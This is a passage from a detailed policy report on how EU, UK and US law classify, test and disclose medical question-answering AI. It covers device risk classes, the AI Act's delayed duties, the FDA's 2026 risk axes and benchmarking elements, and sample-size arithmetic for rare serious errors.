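The difference between informing and driving care is hard to apply to a chatbot. Khan and Saeed point out that the law bases this distinction on the maker's stated purpose, while an AI system's actual influence depends on how people behave. For example, a careful doctor may treat a list of three antibiotics only as information, but a tired doctor may prescribe the first one.

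### Classifying the warfarin question

A tool that tells doctors which antibiotics suit a particular patient is a device because it analyses the patient's data, is meant to benefit that patient and has a medical purpose. A chest infection in someone who takes warfarin is a serious condition but not usually a critical one, and a recommendation about which drug to prescribe drives care, so the table puts the tool in class IIa. If the company that sells the tool also intends it for critically ill patients, the class rises to IIb.

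If the company sells the same tool to patients, it moves to class IIb, because the IMDRF framework treats a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without a professional's help. If the app makes the treatment decision itself, for example by telling the patient to take the next tablet, it could plausibly fall into class III. Khan and Saeed also arrive at class IIb for an invented chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms and advises how urgently they need care, though they stress that this is an illustration.

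Putting the patient version in the stricter class makes sense because no professional is there to catch a mistake. But the class depends on several debatable judgements, and a literal reading of Rule 11 would still support class III for both versions.

### Prof. Valmed

In 2025 Prof. Valmed, a language-model product from the German company Validated Medical Information, received class IIb certification. When a health professional types a clinical question, the software retrieves passages from a library of vetted medical documents, and a language model uses them to write an answer with references.

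For certification at this level, the notified body reviews the maker's quality management system and technical documentation. The documentation includes a clinical evaluation, in which the maker argues that the evidence supports the claimed use. Here the claimed use is supporting professionals, so the certificate does not establish whether a patient could safely use the tool alone.

Prof. Valmed's certification weakens the argument, which Freyer and colleagues attributed to some critics in their article on "AI Doctor", that language models had no route to approval under existing device law. The team searched app stores and the web in November 2024 and listed 16 health applications that used language models, none of them approved as a device in the EU or the United States. Prof. Valmed received its certificate within about a year of that search. The certificate also goes further than the American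 clearance of UpDoc, because Prof. Valmed's language model writes the medical answer itself.

Class IIb describes how much harm an error could do, and a certificate means that the notified body accepted the maker's evidence for the stated purpose. Neither means that the tool answers more accurately than an uncertified rival. Outsiders also have little published evidence to judge by, because the MDR requires makers to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices.

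The certificate also shows that Rule 11 is not always applied literally. A tool that answers questions from across medicine will sometimes influence decisions in which a mistake could kill, so a literal reading would put it in class III.

A more basic difficulty is that a language model can perform tasks outside the purpose its maker declared. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) explains that this matters because, under the MDR, a maker is supposed to define the intended use first, then estimate the risks of that use, reduce them and monitor those that remain. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a tool that helps family doctors decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 for suspected lung cancer. One doctor asks it to look for cancer on an X-ray. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and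 it produces an answer, although its maker never assessed the risks of that use.

They recommend starting with what users might ask and what could go wrong, then working backwards to a purpose that the maker can defend. This is sensible advice for a tool with a limited range of tasks, but it is much harder to follow for a system that accepts any medical question, because no one can list everything users might ask. A maker could block questions outside the tested range, but only if the software can reliably recognise them.

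### General chatbots and disclaimers

If a company has never claimed a medical purpose for its general chatbot, the chatbot is probably not a medical device in the EU, even when it answers a patient's question about their own treatment, such as taking clarithromycin with warfarin, as a certified device would. If it is not a device, the company does not have to classify it, carry out a clinical evaluation or involve a notified body.

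A disclaimer can matter even more here than in the United States. The FDA can look for objective intent, but the MDR defines intended purpose only by what the maker says. That includes advertising, so a company can't disclaim diagnosis in its terms of service and then promote its chatbot as a way to find out what is wrong.

Khan and Saeed call the approach that relies on the maker's description "formalist". They prefer a "functional" approach, under which software can be a device if it actually influences decisions about individual patients. The software must also use data about a particular patient, and its influence must be reasonably foreseeable in the setting where it is used. They apply this approach to a hypothetical program that moves brain scans with a suspected bleed to the top of a radiologist's list. Its maker calls this workflow management, but a patient whose bleed the program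 misses will wait longer for a diagnosis.

The functional approach would close most of the gap, because a company that publishes figures on how many people ask it health questions can hardly claim that this use is unforeseeable. But the approach fits the law's wording less well than Khan and Saeed suggest. They acknowledge that the Snitem judgment kept intended purpose as the decisive criterion, and Philips openly sold its software for prescribing. To follow them, a court would have to read a good deal into the definition and stop the test from covering almost every capable chatbot.

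OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom from the initial launch of ChatGPT Health in January 2026. People there could still ask ordinary ChatGPT the same questions. If strict device rules keep a dedicated health product off the market while the general one remains available, patients may lose any extra safeguards the dedicated product has without gaining any protection.

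Some products reach patients even though they clearly meet the legal definition of a medical device and the law is not enforced against them. According to Freyer and colleagues, the app containing "AI Doctor" appeared at various times among the 50 most popular free health and fitness apps in each of the EU's five largest countries. It opened with a notice that it did not replace professional advice, then offered a choice of cartoon specialists. When a tester described chest pain that got worse on the stairs, the "cardiologist" recommended booking an appointment, but the two doctors who assessed the answer thought the tester needed immediate medical attention. The app already met the existing definition and nobody enforced it, so a broader definition would not have helped.

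### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI across the economy and adds a second set of duties for medical software. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a product covered by one of certain EU safety laws, including the MDR, and that law requires an independent check. Medical AI in class IIa or above is therefore normally high-risk, while class I software normally is not. The Act also lists some specific uses as high-risk, such as deciding which emergency calls get an ambulance first.

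The maker of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. The Act also requires makers to inform users and to design for human oversight. Much of this repeats device law, but Khan and Saeed consider the duties on training data, oversight, resilience and the ability to trace what a system did more distinctive.

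A company that obtains hospital records lawfully and processes them in line with privacy law can still break the AI Act's data rules if the records do not represent the intended patients. For example, a tool for choosing antibiotics for people on warfarin could break these rules if it was tested mainly on healthy adults of working age, because many people who take warfarin are old and take several other drugs.

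A manufacturer can put the evidence for both laws in one set of documents, and the notified body can check compliance with both in a single procedure.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models (also called foundation models), which began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document these models and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. These rules do not require developers to show that a model gives safe medical advice.

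A company that gives another company's model a medical purpose takes on responsibility for the resulting system. For example, a start-up that builds an antibiotic adviser on a large American developer's foundation model becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must account for the system's data and design, although it neither chose the training data nor built the model. The Act obliges the developer to supply the information the start-up needs, but Khan and Saeed warn that a developer outside the EU may not do so, and that the start-up may have no contractual means of forcing it. They advise buyers to make the documents a condition of the purchase. This is good advice for a hospital chain but of limited use to a small firm negotiating with a much larger developer.

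### Where the reforms stand in December 2026

The EU has already postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. A broader reform of device law is still going through the legislature.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | In application since 2 August 2025 |
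| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as emergency dispatch | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for medical devices | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| New Rule 11 and looser links between device law and the AI Act | Proposed, not yet law |

According to the law firm COBALT, systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin must comply only if their design later changes substantially, and the law does not define "substantially". Most products built on language models would lose this exemption within months if switching to a new underlying model counted as a substantial change. Otherwise, a company could launch a product in July 2028 and avoid the duties for years.

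Besides a delay, device makers wanted all AI requirements for devices moved into device law. According to the trade association MedTech Europe, the European Parliament supported this, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, insisted on keeping both sets of duties and prevailed. However, the final text lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection.

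The industry has since turned its attention to reform of the MDR. According to *Medical devices*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), an official evaluation attributed unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks to the current rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 December 2025, would change both the MDR and the AI Act.

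One part rewrites Rule 11. Al Khayat, a Commission official, said the aim was to match software's class more closely to its clinical risk and stop software with little effect on patients from being placed in too high a class, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The new wording follows the IMDRF table, but Al Khayat conceded that the table is hard to put into words. COCIR, a trade association for medical technology manufacturers, objects in its position paper *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" remain too open to interpretation.

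The dispute over these words matters because a favourable reading of "inform" could move software down to class I, where it would usually need no independent check. The software would then also lose the high-risk status that depends on that check, and so avoid the main safeguards of both laws.

The other part moves medical devices from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, but mostly apply to a product in Section B only when the EU writes them into the law for that product. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, opposes the move and wants more guidance instead. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) calls the move "a structural weakening of safeguards" because hospitals already use these systems and replacement rules might come late.

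Supporters can reply that device law already requires risk management and clinical evidence, so a maker gains little by proving the same things twice. This is true of the duplicated duties, but device law covers training data and logging less fully. The outcome depends on whether the EU replaces the duties on training data and logging at the same time as it removes them.

According to the Council of the European Union's progress report *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (5 June 2026), several governments supported a single framework for medical AI, and some wanted stronger powers to write AI requirements into device law. The governments had not yet agreed on a common position, and the Parliament was aiming to vote on its own position in early 2027.

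The Parliament's public health committee voted on 3 December 2026 to keep most of the Commission's proposal, as RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports. The German association TÜV-Verband, whose members include organisations that earn money from independent checks, said the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such checks could create new risks for patients.

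The full Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. If they adopt the move to Section B and it takes effect before August 2028, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems may never apply directly to medical devices.

### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom. Northern Ireland follows the MDR. Great Britain did not adopt the MDR when it left the EU and instead applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older European directives. Under these older rules, much decision support software has fallen into class I, where makers certify their own products. The MHRA has proposed higher classes for riskier software, in line with the IMDRF's approach.

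A company selling the warfarin tool to doctors in Belfast would need a notified body to assess it, while in Birmingham the company might have been able to declare its own compliance. Great Britain also accepts devices with a CE mark, so a company that has already met the stricter EU standard does not need to repeat the process to sell there.

In 2023 the MHRA said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model developed or adapted for a medical purpose is likely to be one. British law therefore leaves the same gap for general chatbots as EU law, and the UK has no equivalent of the AI Act to impose separate duties on the developer.

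The MHRA launched the AI Airlock in 2024 to find out where its rules fail. It is a regulatory sandbox, in which companies and the regulator test products together under controlled conditions. The first group included a Philips system that drafts the summary of a radiology report, and SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. A later group included AI that writes clinical notes. Taking part is not approval, and a company must still meet the ordinary device rules before it sells its product.

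A sandbox suits products like SmartGuideline because the regulator can compare the answers with a known set of guidelines and see how often the model invents or distorts a recommendation. It's less suited to a general chatbot because companies volunteer for the programme with a defined medical product, and a company that denies having one has no reason to apply.

In September 2025 the MHRA also set up the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend a new framework. Alastair Denniston, a professor at the University of Birmingham, chairs it, and Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, is deputy chair. The commission asked the public and the industry whether the present rules are adequate, how to keep patients safe as products change, and how to divide responsibility among makers, health services and clinicians. At a conference in Boston in October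 2026, MHRA and FDA officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

Putting medical software in higher risk classes would bring British rules closer to the EU's and require independent checks on more of the tools doctors use. It would not affect a general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose, because the classes apply only to medical devices and such a chatbot is not one.

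## What proof of reliability could be required before release

Once a medical question-answering system counts as a device, its maker has to show that it is safe and effective. The FDA has not yet decided what would prove this for software that accepts any question and may answer the same one differently each time. Its most detailed ideas are in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026.

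The FDA's discussion paper is neither guidance nor a proposal, so no company has to pass the tests in it. The FDA states that the paper changes no policy, sets no expectations about evidence in future applications, and does not settle whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. Binding rules may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued the main guidance only years later.

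Regulators have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the FDA thinks the range of inputs and outputs for generative devices may be too large for this to be practical. The agency therefore borrows from the training of doctors, as the academic licensing proposals do. Medical schools examine students on a sample of problems and then watch them work, rather than testing them on every patient they will ever meet.

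### The two risk axes

How much proof a company needs would depend on the risk of each function of its product, which the FDA would place on two axes. The activity axis describes how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it:

- non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event
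- action-directing information, such as strongly worded advice to seek emergency care
- action under a health professional's supervision
- fully autonomous action

Actions include assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug and starting a set of hospital orders. The consequences axis rates, from limited to severe, the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies apply to the FDA, gives more of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital, or a diabetic patient how to adjust long-acting insulin, ranks high even though the software only produces text. A system that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat on its own ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment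 for a stroke on its own, because that treatment could cause fatal bleeding in the wrong patient.

The FDA is also considering whether the same answer carries more risk when it goes to a patient instead of a professional, or to a generalist instead of a specialist. It may rate measurements as riskier than their neutral form suggests. A program that reports a patient's oxygen level doesn't tell anyone what to do, but the reader usually can't tell when the number is wrong.

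Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the axes to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The comparison is useful because it shows what the axes leave out. The expected harm from an answer is roughly

e × a × h,

where e is the chance that the answer is seriously wrong, a is the chance that someone acts on a wrong answer before anyone catches it, and h is the harm that follows. The activity axis is a rough guide to a, and the consequences axis to h. Only testing can supply e.

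As an invented example, suppose doctors act on one in five wrong answers about warfarin, because they or a pharmacist catch the rest, while patients at home act on nine in ten. At the same error rate, a version for patients would do 4.5 times as much harm per answer as one for doctors, so its error rate would need to be 4.5 times lower to be equally safe.

The FDA does not specify how much evidence each position on the grid requires. Covington adds that it is unclear how the grid relates to the law's three device classes, and that the grid doesn't help a company find out whether its product is a device.

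### Why "talk to your doctor" does not make an answer less directive

In the FDA's view, an answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on action, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the agency also notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make such an answer less directive.

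A disclaimer lowers the risk only if it changes what the reader does. Suppose a patient on warfarin asks on a Saturday evening about a new prescription for clarithromycin, and the system replies, "Your last INR was 2.4, so a short course is fine. Talk to your doctor if you have any concerns." The disclaimer almost certainly won't change what the patient does that night, because the surgery is closed until Monday and the first sentence has removed any reason to be concerned.

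"Don't take the first tablet until a pharmacist has checked it against your warfarin" also sends the patient to a professional, but here the referral is the advice itself. This answer is as directive as the other one and much safer. Giving such an answer to everyone who asks about any drug could still be a mistake, because people would soon ignore it.

The FDA is also concerned about tools that gradually move from giving general information to directing the user, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes. A patient might ask what warfarin does, then whether antibiotics affect it, then "so am I OK to take this tonight?" A company that tested only single questions would miss the last answer, which matters most. The FDA is therefore considering evaluating products on whole, realistic conversations.

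The U.S. Chamber of Commerce agrees with the FDA about disclaimers but complains that the FDA's position only tells companies what doesn't work. It wants positive criteria and worked examples from different branches of medicine. The request is fair because two companies could now plausibly place the same sentence at different points on the axis.

### The ten benchmarking elements

Evaluation before release would begin with benchmarking: running the product through defined, reusable tests outside the clinic. The company would test the finished product, including its instructions, retrieval, safety filters and interface, not just the underlying foundation model. This makes sense because the triage tests showed that adding a short instruction can noticeably change a model's advice.

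Innolitics lists ten elements that the tests could cover. A company would use those that fit its product's intended use and risk. The limits in the right-hand column are inferences from how such tests work and do not come from the FDA.

| Element | What it would detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies and escalating | Late, absent or needless advice to seek urgent care; false reassurance | Emergencies that a real user describes badly |
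| Staying within scope | Answers outside the intended use after manipulation or a long conversation; needless refusals | Manipulation that no tester has thought of |
| Calibration and deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | Whether users notice the system's doubts |
| Clinical knowledge | Errors about guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions | Knowledge that the system has but fails to use |
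| Gathering and analysing information | Missing follow-up questions; conclusions reached too early | Vague or mistaken replies from real patients |
| Quantitative analysis | Wrong doses for weight or kidney function; wrong units; acceptance of impossible values | A believable number that the user mistyped |
| Communication | Jargon, pressure, or wording that encourages automation bias | What the user does next |
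| Robustness and reproducibility | Answers that change with wording, order or repetition | An error that is the same every time |
| Subgroup performance | Worse answers for some populations, dialects, accents or reading levels | Groups with few or no cases in the test |
| Agentic competence, for systems that carry out tasks | Unsafe plans; unnoticed software errors; irreversible steps without a human check | Faults in hospital software that the test did not include |

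The warfarin question shows why these elements need separate tests. A system can pass on clinical knowledge by stating that clarithromycin raises the INR, but fail on gathering information because it never asks a patient with a cough which other medicines she takes. Tan and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising guideline recommendations and following them. If the FDA required a pass mark for each of the ten elements, instead of allowing companies to average the results, an excellent score for knowledge could not hide a dangerously low one for gathering information.

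Some of the elements also conflict. A system could avoid missing emergencies by sending every caller to the emergency department, or stay within its scope by refusing every question. The FDA's design therefore counts needless escalation and needless refusal as failures.

Public tests share MedQA's weaknesses, especially that models may have seen the questions in training. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, the FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep test data hidden from developers. A shared hidden exam would also let reviewers compare products, which they can't do if every company writes its own. However, no shared exam will suit every intended use, so the agency would also consider tests that companies design for their own products.

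Simulated patients are another possible shortcut. The FDA suggests that they could standardise and automate testing, but asks how companies should account for the difference between synthetic and real data. In the Oxford experiment, simulated patients did much better than the real participants, so a company that relied on the simulations would probably have overestimated its product.

### The five forms of clinical confirmation

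Good benchmark results don't guarantee good results in practice. The FDA said in 2025 that static benchmarks and tests on past data are not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world settings, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*. Coleman (2026), of the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, writes that AI devices in general often do well in testing but perform less reliably on patients whose data differ from those used in development. A company would therefore confirm its benchmark results under real or realistic conditions, in one of five ways.

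Retrospective evaluation runs the product on questions or records from real patients, with synthetic ones added where real ones are scarce. It is cheap enough to run on thousands of cases, and it would show whether a system that handles tidy exam questions fails on messages like "been on the blood thinner since my op, is this ok". But it can't test the rest of a conversation, because if the system responds to an old message by asking about other medicines, the patient isn't there to answer.

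In shadow deployment, the system runs in a working clinic, but the people giving care don't see its output. A hospital might discover that its record assistant overlooks warfarin whenever another clinic prescribed it. But because doctors don't see the answers, the hospital can't learn whether a tired doctor would have believed them. A hidden chatbot also can't ask the patient questions, so this method is better suited to tools that read records than to chatbots.

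Standardised patient interactions solve that problem with trained actors. An actor can wait to mention the warfarin until the system asks, and can repeat the consultation for each new version. But the training is also a weakness, because actors leave out important symptoms only when instructed to, while the Oxford participants were ordinary people who did so unintentionally.

Clinicians can also judge the system's answers to real cases, with or without knowing where the answers came from. The Harvard and Beth Israel emergency study used this method. An experienced doctor may spot an error that no scoring rubric covers. But the reviewers see only the written record, and they don't test how a frightened patient would interpret the answer.

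A prospective study recruits people and then tracks the decisions they make, and it may assign them at random to use the system or not. Done well, it can show whether people make better decisions with the system than without it. But it is slow, and the company may have replaced the model by the time it ends. It is also poor at finding rare errors. If a serious error occurs once in 10,000 answers, a trial that collects 600 answers has about a 6% chance of including at least one.

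The FDA stresses that it might not require a prospective study in every case. Blinded adjudication may well be enough for a reference tool that gives doctors non-urgent information. The case for a study with real users is much stronger when a system tells patients whether to seek emergency care, because in the Oxford experiment the models' own accuracy poorly predicted what their users decided.

### How many cases a company would need

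Lenz considers the choice of sample size and statistical method to be the hard part of clinical confirmation, and the FDA has asked for advice on it. For serious errors, the basic calculation is simple. Suppose that testers put n independent cases to a system and find no serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

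(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a system makes no errors in n test cases, its error rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. After 300 cases without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 cases without an error.

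Even that rate may be too high for a popular product. If one in 10,000 of the 300 million people who bring health questions to ChatGPT each week got a seriously wrong answer, that would be 30,000 people a week.

A single serious error during the test raises the number of cases needed to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. Good systems will often fail the smaller test, which requires 30,000 cases without a serious error. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 74% chance. A company would be wise to plan a larger test that allows for a few errors.

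Bad systems can also pass by luck, especially if the company may keep trying. A system with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-case test, and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts on fresh cases. The FDA suggests that companies set their methods and pass marks in advance. This helps, but companies would also have to set the number of attempts in advance and report any that fail.

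Marking 30,000 answers at five minutes each would take a clinician 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The FDA is open to having another language model judge the answers, provided it meets the same standard of independence from the company and the model developer as a human expert. Innolitics has promoted this idea since 2024 and suggests, for example, that experts mark 1,000 reports to train a model to judge the other 9,000.

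An automatic judge makes a test of this size affordable but weakens the result. If the judge catches a share d of serious errors, the upper limit on the error rate becomes 3/(d × n). With a judge that catches 80%, a test of 30,000 cases that finds no serious errors shows only that the error rate is below 1 in 8,000, and the company needs 37,500 cases to reach the original target. To estimate d, human experts would have to check the judge against a large collection of answers with known serious errors.

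### Why reworded questions are not independent cases

The easiest way to collect 30,000 cases is to write 300 questions and reword each one 100 times. The rule of three doesn't apply to these cases, because it assumes that one result doesn't help predict the next. A model that has wrongly learned that clarithromycin is safe with warfarin will probably give the wrong answer to most of the 100 versions. Likewise, once a model has answered one version correctly because it learned the interaction, the other 99 right answers add little evidence of its reliability.

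In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses about four unmistakable emergencies. If those were 128 independent cases, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 2.3%. But if the wording hardly affects the result, there were effectively only four cases, one for each illness. The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/4), which is needed for such a small sample, then gives an upper limit of 53%.

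Most tests lie somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 300 questions in 100 versions each and ρ at 0.5, the 30,000 cases are worth about 594. The upper limit is then about 1 in 200, fifty times worse than the company would have reported.

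Rewording questions is a useful test of robustness, but a company needs to test the system on different medical problems to estimate how often it is wrong across medicine.

The test problems should also resemble the questions that users ask, but a sample that does so may include few of the most dangerous ones. If one question in 1,000 concerns a dangerous drug interaction, a random sample of 30,000 would contain about 30 of them. Even if the system answered all of these correctly, its true error rate on such questions, where a mistake could kill, could still be nearly 10%. A regulator would have to ask for extra cases of the most dangerous kinds and set a separate error limit for them.

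### What to compare an answer with

All of this assumes that testers can recognise a serious error. They often can, for example when a system tells a patient to double their warfarin dose. But when a doctor asks which antibiotic to give a patient on warfarin, there is no single correct answer to check the system's answer against.

Digital Health Insights quotes two comparators that the FDA suggests for such cases: a panel of qualified clinicians "whose consensus reflects the applicable standard of care", and "a median clinician in practice". The second comparison would test whether the device does at least as well as the median clinician on the same task. The agency recognises that it would have to decide whether to use generalists or specialists.

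An expert panel can list acceptable and dangerous answers before the test, and the same list then applies to every product. This works less well when experts disagree, as they did over whether the asthma patient in the Mount Sinai scenarios had to go to the emergency department. A comparison with practising clinicians doesn't require experts to agree. Independent experts can rate both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them, as specialists did for MYCIN's treatment plans in 1979. However, this comparison sets a lower standard, because half of all clinicians are no better than the median one.

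Such a comparison is practical for ordinary quality. Suppose the system and the clinicians both give acceptable answers 90% of the time, and the company wants to show that its system is at most five percentage points worse. With the usual statistical settings (a 2.5% risk of wrongly passing a system that is five points worse, and an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good), it needs about 565 answers from each side. If both sides make one dangerous error in every 10,000 answers, however, showing that the system's error rate is less than double the clinicians' takes about 157,000 answers from each. No company will persuade doctors to write that many, so for the worst errors a fixed limit is more practical than a comparison with clinicians.

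Two other comparisons would often be more informative for a regulator. Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA might evaluate the clinician and the device as a team, which makes sense for a tool that doctors consult. The agency also asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with what would happen without it, such as a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. That is the relevant comparison for a patient alone on a Saturday evening, when the median doctor isn't available. But a poor product could pass this test because its users have nothing better, so the test should supplement a limit on dangerous errors, not replace it.

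### What the comments say

The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, which gave widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter reports that the commenters included patients, health care providers and device companies.

The American Medical Association calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. This is compatible with the FDA's grid but doesn't settle who should produce the evidence. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that other provider groups want technology companies to be accountable for the safety and performance of their devices. These groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is persuasive for evidence before release, because a clinic that buys a tool can't run 30,000 cases and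 rarely knows what instructions the company has given the model.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose letter draws on comments from device makers and foundation model companies, supports the two axes in principle. It wants the FDA to use them to decide how much evidence a product needs, but not to turn them into a new system of device classes. It also worries that sharp steps in the requirements could lead companies to design products to stay just below a boundary without making them safer.

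The Chamber also objects to treating products for patients as riskier merely because patients use them. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. The distinction is sound, but fewer products fall into the first group than the Chamber implies. Many people who ask a chatbot about their health never follow up with a doctor, so a company should have to show that the appointment usually happens before regulators treat its product as lower risk.

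Developers disagree about how much has to change. Innolitics welcomes the competency approach, especially the suggestion that closer monitoring after release could justify lighter evidence before it. AdvaMed, the main lobby group for device makers, argued after an earlier FDA meeting that the agency's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology thought the agency's procedures needed updating (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

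Patient and consumer groups have generally asked for stricter requirements. In 2024 the consumer organisation Public Citizen urged the FDA to impose special requirements on generative AI devices below the highest risk class, including robust monitoring and notices to users. In a separate consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients called for stronger reporting after release, according to Healthcare Dive. In *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, Ruttenberg (2026), a neuroscientist and autism advocate, criticises the August paper for never mentioning neurodivergent users. His criticism points to a weakness in subgroup testing, because a company can report excellent results for every group it tested without knowing how its system performs for an autistic patient who takes a figure of speech literally.

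### Objections to "competency" and doubts about legal authority

The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests that a system has general, human-like ability. It would prefer companies to show how reliably a product performs particular tasks, where it fails and what uncertainty remains. There is good reason to assess tasks separately. Exams work for doctors partly because people who have one ability tend to have related ones. Someone who can explain how clarithromycin affects warfarin will normally think to ask what else a patient takes. A language model may explain the interaction correctly but leave out that question, so a pass in one area is weaker evidence about other areas than it would be for a doctor.

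However, the Chamber's list of tasks includes gathering information, forming an assessment, choosing treatments and recognising when to escalate, which all overlap with the FDA's ten elements. The two sides largely agree on what to test, but differ more on what a company could claim after passing. The Chamber's narrower wording would protect patients better, because "correctly identified 98% of listed drug interactions" is harder to misunderstand than "clinically competent".

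Lenz instead objects that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device makers already call verification and validation, and that new names may confuse companies that have to fit them into existing quality systems. She also thinks the FDA has skipped a step. A pass mark should follow from a specification of what the product must do, and the agency doesn't discuss how to write one for a device whose outputs vary. For example, a company can hardly set a limit for dangerous answers about warfarin until it has decided whether its product should answer such questions.

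Some experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and warn of confusion between regulators, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, so an assessment modelled on a medical licence could lead to disputes over which of them decides whether an autonomous system may treat patients.

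Lenz thinks that the FDA's ideas about premarket evidence fit within its existing processes, while its ideas about control after release may need new powers. But existing law also limits how the agency could use a competency test. As the Chamber points out, a high position on the risk grid can't by itself determine a device's legal class or its route to market. UpDoc, for example, won clearance by comparison with an older insulin system. Unless the FDA writes new requirements for a type of device, or Congress changes the law, a company could argue that comparing its device with a suitable older product is enough and that it doesn't have to pass a competency test.

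## What developers must disclose, and to whom

A system can pass every test before release and still leave people knowing little about it. The information they need depends on who they are. For example, a 50-page validation report is of little use to a patient who takes warfarin, and telling a hospital that two products both use AI does not help it choose between them. The law sets different disclosure duties for four kinds of recipient.

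| Recipient | Information | Main rules | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | That AI wrote the answer, and how to reach a person | California's laws AB 3030 and AB 489; Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | Ask a professional before acting |
| Clinician | The sources and patient facts behind an answer | US decision support exemption; Article 13 of the AI Act | Check the answer before prescribing |
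| Hospital or other buyer | Intended patients, test results, known limits | HTI-1, a US rule on health record software, until 28 December 2026; Article 13 | Compare products, and reject or restrict one |
| Regulator | Full technical files, including trade secrets | Device law; the AI Act | Refuse permission or demand changes |

### Telling patients that AI wrote the answer

AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to California hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The notice must appear at the top of a letter and stay on the screen throughout an online chat. The law exempts messages about appointments and bills, and any message that a licensed professional has read and reviewed.

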